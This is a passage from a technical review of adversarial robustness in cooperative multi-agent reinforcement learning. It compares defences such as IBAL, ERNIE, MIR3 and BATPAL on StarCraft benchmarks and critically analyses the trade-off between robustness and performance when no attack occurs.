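The interaction-breaking attack is also much stronger than the others on some maps. On 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, the small group contains at most one agent, and in testing the attack forces the small group's actions with probability 1. The team therefore loses control of an attacked agent for the whole game, whereas a Wolfpack attack lasts four time steps.

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues disabled one randomly chosen unit, which stood still for the whole game. The table compares win rates in percent under the interaction-breaking attack ("attack") and with one disabled unit ("disabled").

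| Map | QMIX, attack | QMIX, disabled | WALL, attack | WALL, disabled | IBAL, attack | IBAL, disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.3 | 25.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 6.2 | 5.2 | 26.2 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 2s3z | 3.1 | 0.0 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| 8m | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 25.4 | 88.4 | 87.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 18.8 | 80.8 | 18.8 | 80.2 | 91.3 | 99.0 |
| MMM | 0.0 | 51.0 | 13.5 | 77.1 | 88.7 | 92.7 |

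On the first four maps, QMIX and WALL did almost as badly with one disabled unit as they did under attack. Losing a unit could therefore explain much of their poor results under attack there, even if broken interaction played no special role. The two largest maps are more informative because QMIX and WALL often won there without one of their nine or ten units but rarely won under the attack, which can target up to four agents and hides the two groups from each other.

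IBAL mostly remained robust when units were disabled, even though it had never trained with a disabled unit. On 8m, injured units fell back while a healthier one held the front, and the survivors then concentrated their fire on one enemy. The exception was 3m, where IBAL won 78.3% of games under attack but only 25.0% with a disabled Marine. With two disabled units, IBAL won 71.0% of games on 1c3s5z and 58.1% on MMM, compared with 50.0% and 27.1% for WALL. No team could cope with two disabled units on the other maps.

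The researchers also lowered the units' starting health. On 8m, IBAL won 89.8% of games and WALL 70.8% after a 15% reduction, but 20.0% and 1.7% after a 20% reduction. The sudden drop is probably due to the number of shots needed to kill a Marine. A Marine has 45 health points and loses six per shot from another Marine, so it dies after seven shots if its health is reduced by 10% or 15%, but after six if it is reduced by 20%.

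### What IBAL needs to work

Lee and colleagues found that removing either the masking or the forced actions from IBAL substantially lowered the win rate on 8m with one disabled unit. Masking random features still helped, but less than masking the most informative ones. Too little masking had a limited effect, and too much prevented the team from learning well.

Another experiment kept the choice of features but changed what the attack did to them during training. Full IBAL, which sets them to zero, won 88.4% of games on 8m. A version that added random noise to the same features won 78.1%, and one that used FGSM won 38.5%. On MMM, the win rates were 88.7%, 71.9% and 77.6%. According to the paper, these tests also had one disabled unit, but full IBAL's figures match its results under the interaction-breaking attack. If the tests used that attack, the 8m result is a particularly clear case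 of overfitting, because training with distorted features did not prepare the team for missing ones.

SMAC's predictable openings might also explain IBAL's success. A team that trains with masked observations might learn a routine that hardly uses them, as Ellis and colleagues' teams did. SMACv2 makes this harder by varying the units and starting positions. Under the interaction-breaking attack, IBAL won 48.8%, 33.1% and 50.4% of games on three SMACv2 tasks, while the best of the other teams won 26.6%, 26.5% and 21.9%. Fixed openings therefore don't fully explain IBAL's advantage, although it was much smaller here than on the original maps. The advantage also doesn't depend on QMIX. With MAPPO, IBAL won at least 95% of games under its own attack on three SMAC maps, and no other method won more than 45.3%.

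### A study of 13 perturbations

In a larger study, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of perturbation without using their own attack or defence. They trained 3,060 teams, covering 34 training configurations, 18 tasks and five random seeds, and tested each team in 27 evaluation settings. They report that the resulting 82,620 experiments took about 230,000 GPU-hours.

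The tasks were simulations of robot hands, drone swarms, traffic and power grids. The researchers used three learners: MAPPO, its relative HAPPO, and MADDPG, the algorithm that M3DDPG extends. They tested each team under 13 perturbations:

- Six changed observations, using random noise, a gradient attack that looks one step ahead, or a learned attack. Each came in two versions, one affecting all agents slightly and the other affecting one agent more strongly.
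- Six changed actions, using random actions, the worst action at each step, or a learned policy, again in the same two versions.
- One changed the environment, for example the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity. The score was the worst of 50 runs with different settings.

Another 13 tests measured *resilience*, the team's ability to recover after a perturbation disrupts it and then stops. The remaining test had no perturbation.

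Li and colleagues then asked whether teams that did well under one perturbation also did well under others. Team performance was significantly less correlated between observation, action and environment perturbations than within each of these categories. The correlation was also lower between perturbations of one agent and perturbations of all agents. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness "can not generalize" across these categories.

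The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because none of the teams had trained against an adversary. The correlations show how well ordinary teams coped with different perturbations, not how a team that has learned to resist action attacks would cope with false observations. Lower correlation also doesn't mean no correlation. The statistical test appears to count every pair of perturbations twice, since it uses 156 correlations and 13 perturbations form only 78 pairs. Counting each pair once would weaken the result, though the difference between observation, action and environment changes would probably remain significant.

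The comparison of learning algorithms comes closer to testing transfer. MADDPG was more robust to perturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to perturbed observations. Li and colleagues attribute the first result to the noise that MADDPG adds to its agents' actions throughout training. If they are right, training with perturbed actions helped against perturbed actions but didn't give the same advantage against perturbed observations.

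### The effect of training settings

Ordinary training settings influenced the scores more than the choice of learner did in nine of the 18 tasks. Li and colleagues found that three changes generally helped:

- a higher learning rate for the value network than for the policy;
- Leaky ReLU, an activation function that still passes a small signal when its input is negative;
- more exploration with MAPPO and HAPPO.

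Sharing one network among all agents, a common practice, often lowered the scores, possibly because the agents then share the network's weaknesses. Generalized advantage estimation, which estimates how much better an action is than average, and PopArt, which rescales the value targets, are standard in PPO-based training but also lowered scores on these tasks. Neither had much effect in extra tests on SMAC, so the advice to switch them off may not apply to the StarCraft experiments.

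With the best settings for each task, robustness improved by 34.8% on average and resilience by 60.3%. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the settings using the same kinds of scores that they reported. Their advice on early stopping has the same problem. They saved the version of each team with the best combined score for ordinary performance, robustness and resilience, so it was bound to do at least as well as the final version on that score.

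### ERNIE and smooth policies

If no set of training attacks can cover every kind, a team might do better to learn a policy that is hard to disturb in general. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*. Their method, ERNIE, limits how fast an agent's policy changes with its observation. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

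$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} D\big(\pi(o+\delta),\, \pi(o)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the agent's action distributions with and without the perturbation $\delta$. The algorithm searches for the small perturbation that changes the agent's behaviour most, whether or not the change is harmful. It doesn't need a learned adversary or an estimate of the damage.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that if rewards and transitions change gradually with the state, there is a smooth policy whose return is close to the best possible. Battles in SMAC don't fully meet this condition, because a single step out of range leaves a unit unable to attack.

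A smooth policy limits the damage from small perturbations, but the limit may be too loose to be useful. At a discount factor of 0.99, Zhang and colleagues' single-agent bound is informative only if the perturbation shifts the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. If the perturbation can change each feature by 0.1, the policy would have to be so smooth that changing every feature by 1 shifted those probabilities by at most about five percentage points. Such an agent would hardly react to an enemy. The guarantee also covers only small changes, so it does not apply to masking. A deployed QMIX agent is not smooth in this sense, because a tiny change in its Q-values can change which action it chooses.

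In Lee and colleagues' tests for IBAL, ERNIE averaged 85% under FGSM, 72% under ROMANCE's attack, 55% under Wolfpack and 7% under the interaction-breaking attack. ERNIE improved on ordinary QMIX under FGSM and Wolfpack, but a team trained with random observation noise did about as well as ERNIE in all four tests, so ERNIE's search for the most disruptive perturbation gave no clear advantage. ERNIE added about 8% to QMIX's training time, whereas ATLA, ROMANCE and WALL each more than doubled it.

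These results may underestimate ERNIE. When Li and colleagues retrained it with settings they had tuned on ordinary teams, its robustness improved by an average of 65.8% over their default settings. However, this figure compares tuned ERNIE with default ERNIE, not with an ordinary team using the same tuned settings, and the learners and tasks were different from those in the StarCraft tests.

### MIR3 and agents that react less

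Training can also limit how much an agent's actions depend on what it has observed. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIR3, a method that trains the team without attacks and subtracts from its return a penalty proportional to the mutual information between each agent's history and its action.

For example, suppose a teammate moves left or right with equal frequency to show an agent which side needs help. The team wins if the agent goes to the correct side. A compromised teammate always moves to the wrong side.

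| How often the agent follows | Mutual information | Wins with an honest teammate | Wins with a compromised teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 | 100% | 0% |
| 75% of the time | 0.13 | 75% | 25% |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 50% | 50% |

As the agent's actions reveal less about its teammate's signal, its worst-case performance improves. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from overreacting to other agents without requiring a search for the most damaging one.

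Li, Xu and colleagues treat robustness as a problem of probabilistic inference and prove, under certain assumptions, that reducing this information raises a lower bound on the team's robustness to harmful actions by teammates. Robustness itself may not improve, because it may already be well above the bound. The team also never sees an attack in training, so the argument depends on ordinary games containing enough of the situations that matter under attack. The result concerns teammates' actions and doesn't automatically extend to corrupted observations.

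MIR3's developers report that, in StarCraft II and robot-swarm tasks, it withstood worst-case adversaries better than methods that trained against them. Independent evidence is scarce. Lee and colleagues cite MIR3 but did not test it, and the study of 13 perturbations, which shares several researchers with MIR3, retrained only ERNIE. SMAC would also be a questionable test of MIR3. An agent that follows a fixed routine has no mutual information between its history and its action at each time step, so on maps where such routines win, agents trained with MIR3 could reduce the penalty to zero without learning to cope with an unreliable teammate.

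## Performance when nothing is attacked

An agent that ignores its teammate's signals is safe from a compromised teammate, but in the earlier signalling example it wins only half its games with an honest teammate. Most teams will probably face no attack most of the time, so a defence that lowers performance this much could do more harm than the attacks it guards against.

Hardening can lower clean performance for several reasons. The most robust policy may be worse than other policies when there is no attack. The team may have had too little practice without attacks. Or training may have settled on a poor policy even though a better one exists. Only the first problem is unavoidable, since more or better training could fix the other two.

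### When caution is worth its price

In the two-attack game, the cautious policy wins 80% of games without an attack and the ordinary policy wins 95%. Under either attack, cautious wins 60% and ordinary wins 30%. If the adversary attacks in a share $p$ of games, using A and B equally often, the average win rates are

$$\text{ordinary: } 0.95 - 0.65p \qquad\qquad \text{cautious: } 0.80 - 0.20p$$

Both policies win 73.3% of games at $p = 1/3$. The cautious policy wins more only if the adversary attacks more than a third of the games. The two counter-policies average $0.70 - 0.20p$, always ten points below the cautious policy, so they are never the best choice against this even mix.

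In general, the threshold is the clean loss divided by the sum of the clean loss and the gain under attack, here 15/(15 + 30). A designer who cares only about worst-case performance would choose the cautious policy however rare attacks are. Because the adversary can always do nothing, a policy's clean return can't be lower than its worst-case return, but the worst-case objective doesn't reward any clean return above that.

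The conflict between robustness and clean performance is harsher in Han and colleagues' matching game. Suppose the game is equally likely to start in either state, and the adversary either swaps the two states in every observation or does nothing. Whatever the agents do, each step earns a point in exactly one of these two cases. A policy's returns with and without the swap therefore add up to 100, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. Memory doesn't help, because in both cases the observed state changes after a match and stays the same after a mismatch, so agents could detect the swap only from the reward.

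Clean performance and robustness do not conflict if the permitted perturbations never change which action is best. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* builds on a single-agent theory that makes this assumption. Under it, an agent that takes the best action for the state it sees also takes the best action for the true state, so the best clean policy is also the most robust one. The paper argues that the assumption holds in most practical tasks. It seems less safe for a SMAC team, where a small change in an enemy's apparent distance can decide whether an agent should shoot or move closer.

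### Teams that can recognise an attack

A team that always knew whether it was under attack, even without knowing which attack it faced, could play the ordinary policy in clean games and the cautious one in attacked games. Its average win rate would be $0.95 - 0.35p$.

| Share of games attacked | Ordinary | Cautious | Switching with a perfect alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 88.5% | 78% | 91.5% |
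| 33.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 70% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 60% | 60% |

The alarm removes the whole clean loss but doesn't improve on the cautious policy's 60% under attack.

Real alarms are sometimes wrong, so the team should apply the one-third threshold to the probability that the current game is under attack, given whether the alarm has sounded. Suppose an alarm sounds in 90% of attacked games and 10% of clean ones. If the adversary attacks one game in ten, half of all alarms are genuine, so the team should play cautiously when one sounds. If the adversary attacks one game in 20, only 32% of alarms are genuine, and the team does slightly better by ignoring them. An alarm may also come too late in a short battle.

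BATPAL, which estimates whether an adversary controls a teammate and how severe the adversary is, provides some evidence that recognizing adversaries protects clean performance. When Kazari and Dán removed its belief network, the clean score on the navigation task fell from 1.00 to 0.81. With the true type supplied, the score was 1.02 (the scale allows scores slightly above 1). On 2s3z, removing the network lowered the clean win rate only from 98% to 96%, but a team that wins 96% of the time without the network has little room to improve with it.

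Estimating which teammate is compromised, if any, doesn't guarantee a good clean score. EIR-MAPPO also does this, but its clean score on the foraging task was 0.59, compared with 0.97 for ordinary MAPPO.

### Too little practice without attacks

The switching team in the table also shows how a lack of clean practice can do harm. If every training game includes an attack, switching and always playing cautiously both win 60%, so the team gains nothing in training by switching. If 5% of training games are clean, switching is better by only 0.75 percentage points on average, which noise in the training results can easily hide. A lack of clean practice would also explain why Gleave and colleagues' runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker unless its training included one.

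BATPAL's teams rarely trained without an adversary. Kazari and Dán made every combination of victim and severity band equally likely in training, and added having no adversary as one more equally likely option. With five agents and four bands, one round in 21 was clean, and with the ten agents on MMM, one in 41 was. BATPAL still won 98% of its clean games on 2s3z and all of them on MMM. Raising the number of bands from three to five made clean rounds even rarer, but clean scores stayed the same or rose slightly in all four tasks. Games against very mild adversaries may have substituted for clean practice.

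IBAL, which hides parts of a team from each other, trains on more games without an attack. It draws the size of the small group at random from zero up to a maximum, and there is no attack when the size is zero. With Lee and colleagues' settings, half of the training games were clean on the three smaller SMAC maps and one in five on the three larger ones. IBAL won about 99% of its clean games on both sets of maps, so any effect of the amount of clean training is too small to see there.

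Slow learning can also lower a team's score when nothing is attacked. Kazari and Dán trained the Gen-Maxmin team with a learning rate of 0.0001, a fifth of the rate for BATPAL, but for the same number of time steps. They chose this rate because Liu and colleagues' results favour a protagonist that learns more slowly than its adversary. Gen-Maxmin's clean score on the foraging task was 0.79. Longer training would show how much of the shortfall is due to slow learning.

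### Training that stops at a poor policy

The clearest evidence that training gets stuck comes from single-agent experiments. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* compares standard training with training against the strongest adversary on four simulated robots. The adversary corrupts the robot's observations. The table gives returns without an attack and the lowest average return under any of six attacks.

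| Robot | Standard, clean | Adversarial, clean | Standard, worst attack | Adversarial, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training reduced clean return by between 32% and 72%. If the worst attack occurred in some episodes and no attack in the others, the break-even share of attacked episodes, calculated with the threshold formula, would be about 44% for Ant, 52% for Hopper, 73% for Walker2d and 74% for Half-Cheetah. With losses this large, adversarial training improves average return only if attacks are very common.

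In the paper's theory, the best clean policy is also the most robust one, so the paper attributes the loss to the training process. Under assumptions about how smoothly the returns change, it proves that adversarial training approaches a *stationary point*, where no small change to the policy helps. This point need not be the best policy, and standard training has the same limitation. However, the strongest adversary adds stationary points where the policy is robust but has low returns.

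Suppose a cautious team in the two-attack game could learn to switch policies, but would win only 50% of games under attack while its switching was half-learned. Training under constant attack would then discourage the first steps towards switching, because they lower the win rate from 60% to 50%. If the adversary were weaker for a while, the team would lose fewer games at this stage and might learn to switch fully.

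The paper's own method, BARPO, works on a similar principle. It adjusts the adversary's strength during training and combines adversarial with standard training, while keeping the same best policy as the goal. The paper reports that BARPO consistently achieved better returns than plain adversarial training, both with and without attacks. This is strong evidence against a real conflict between robustness and clean performance, because it shows that the earlier policy's loss of clean performance was unnecessary.

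Older results also show that adversarial training does not inevitably cause large clean losses, even for single agents. Zhang and colleagues' best ATLA agent for Half-Cheetah earned more than twice as much reward as the adversarially trained one in the table, both without an attack and under the PA-AD attack, although its memory and its penalty on abrupt changes may have helped. In the adversarial herding study, training against a single adversary changed the normalised clean return of three robots by at most 0.05.

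### Attack-free scores in the multi-agent studies

In BATPAL's tests, the hardened teams' scores without an attack differed widely on two tasks and hardly at all on some others. The SMAC scores below are win rates, and the foraging and navigation scores are scaled rewards. Kazari and Dán give no scores for ordinary MAPPO on the last two maps.

| Task | MAPPO | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP |
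|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Navigation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 2s3z | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MMM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1c3s5z | not given | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 11m | not given | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Kazari and Dán conclude that BATPAL performs at least as well as MAPPO when nobody attacks. The scores are consistent with that, but BATPAL's advantage is never more than three points, and the scores come without a measure of spread. BATPAL did avoid the large losses that competing methods had on the foraging task.

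RAP won every clean game on MMM, an easy task, but scored only 0.57 on navigation and 0.71 on foraging. Testing only on MMM would have missed the loss in clean performance from training against a population.

The scaling also affects how large the losses look. Foraging rewards ranged from 0.4 to 0.74, so EIR-MAPPO's score of 0.59 corresponds to a reward of about 0.60, and MAPPO's 0.97 to about 0.73. EIR-MAPPO's reward was therefore about 18% lower than MAPPO's, although its scaled score was 39% lower.

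Two of the other studies tested QMIX teams on the same six SMAC maps. The table below shows their clean win rates. The first five columns of results come from Yuan and colleagues, who developed ROMANCE. The last three come from Lee and colleagues, who trained QMIX and ROMANCE again to compare them with IBAL.

| Map | QMIX | One adversary (RARL) | RAP | Random attacks | ROMANCE | QMIX, rerun | ROMANCE, rerun | IBAL |
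|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 92.8 | 96.4 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 99.5 |
| 3m | 97.9 | 86.0 | 91.3 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 98.6 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 98.3 | 80.6 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| 8m | 98.2 | 95.3 | 91.7 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 92.8 | 98.1 | 99.3 |
| MMM | 95.8 | 89.3 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 94.8 | 99.7 |
| 1c3s5z | 88.8 | 76.9 | 86.7 | 93.1 | 93.9 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
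| Average | 95.3 | 87.4 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 99.3 |

In Yuan and colleagues' tests, training against one learned adversary lowered the win rate by about eight percentage points on average, while ROMANCE had no average loss. Ordinary QMIX was significantly better than ROMANCE on one map, significantly worse on another and about equal on the remaining four. Yuan and colleagues attribute the single-adversary method's poor results to its focus on the worst case, which they say makes the team too pessimistic. But on 3s_vs_3z, that method's 95% confidence interval extended 27.5 points either side of the mean, so some runs must have done far worse than others. If training for the worst case really conflicted with performing well without attacks, it should lower the win rate in every run, so the wide spread suggests that training sometimes got stuck.

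Teams trained against random attacks did as well in games without attacks as teams trained against ROMANCE's carefully chosen ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that random attacks and weak adversaries help a team explore during training, which would explain why some teams trained against attacks beat ordinary QMIX.

The reruns show that clean comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. On 1c3s5z, ordinary QMIX won 88.8% of its clean games in the first study and 98.8% in the second, where ROMANCE's five-point lead over it disappeared. The ten-point difference between two versions of the same unhardened baseline is larger than most of the clean gains and losses in the table.

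In the second study, all nine types of team won between 96.5% and 99.3% of their clean games, averaged over the six maps, although they performed very differently under the interaction-breaking attack. MAPPO versions of six of the training methods also won at least 95% of their clean games on three maps. These results rule out a large drop in clean performance on the original SMAC maps, but they can't show whether hardening would reduce it on a harder task.

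The same caution applies to ATSA, which Zhou and colleagues say maintains "outstanding performance" when nothing is perturbed. On maps like these six, a method could win nearly every game without perturbations and still be no better than the other methods.

### Scores below the ceiling

Lee and colleagues also tested six types of team on SMACv2, where units and starting positions vary, and on a larger foraging task. The table gives clean success rates in percent for the tasks that left the most room for improvement. In the foraging task with 10 or 15 agents, every team had a success rate of at least 92%.

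| Task | QMIX | Random noise | Random actions | FGSM | ATLA | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMACv2, Terran | 60.9 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 78.1 |
| SMACv2, Zerg | 45.3 | 48.4 | 35.9 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 51.6 |
| SMACv2, Protoss | 54.7 | 62.2 | 59.4 | 56.9 | 59.4 | 77.2 |
| Foraging, five agents | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 73.0 | 83.0 |

IBAL had the highest clean score on all four tasks, so hardening may have improved clean performance. Lee and colleagues suggest that IBAL also makes teams robust to the randomness of SMACv2. This is plausible, because a team that has practised with missing information about its teammates may cope better when those teammates start in unfamiliar places. Other kinds of hardening had mixed effects. Training with random forced actions raised the clean score by 11 points with Terran units but lowered it by nine with Zerg units, and ATLA lowered it by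 seven points on the foraging task.

These differences are less certain than they look. Many of the SMACv2 means and standard deviations match what two training runs with 32 test games each would produce. For example, QMIX's 60.9% with a standard deviation of 2.2 fits one run with 19 wins and another with 20. If each team played only 64 test games, IBAL's 17-point lead with Terran units is about twice its standard error, which doesn't include the variation between training runs. With Protoss units, QMIX's standard deviation was 20.8 points, almost as large as IBAL's 22.5-point lead.

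### What a fair comparison needs

Showing that hardening preserves clean performance requires a comparison with an unhardened team that had an equal chance to learn. Lee and colleagues partly met this requirement by starting every team from the same kind of partly trained QMIX model and training each for 10 million time steps. BATPAL trained for much longer than ordinary MAPPO needed to converge. Training the baseline to convergence is a reasonable substitute for an equal budget, but MAPPO may have converged to a poor policy that restarting training a few times would have avoided.

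The unhardened team also needs to be tuned as carefully as the hardened one. Lee and colleagues searched for good values of IBAL's additional settings but used standard settings for QMIX, which reduce its random exploration to the minimum within the first 50,000 of 10 million time steps (0.5% of training). If attacks help mainly by making a team explore, an unhardened team that explored for longer might gain just as much. Testing this would be easy and would show whether IBAL's advantage on SMACv2 without attacks is related to robustness.

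The tasks must be hard enough for a drop in performance to show. When teams win almost every game, a real difference between them takes many games to detect. For a gap between win rates of 97% and 95% to be twice its standard error, each team needs about 770 test games. In a test of 32 games, a single game changes the win rate by more than three percentage points.

More test games can't replace more training runs, because two runs of the same method can produce very different policies. A study should report the result of every run, or at least the spread across runs. An average loss of eight points could mean that every team plays a little too cautiously, or that one run in ten failed almost completely. A designer can avoid the failed run by training several teams and keeping the best, but that won't help if every team is too cautious.
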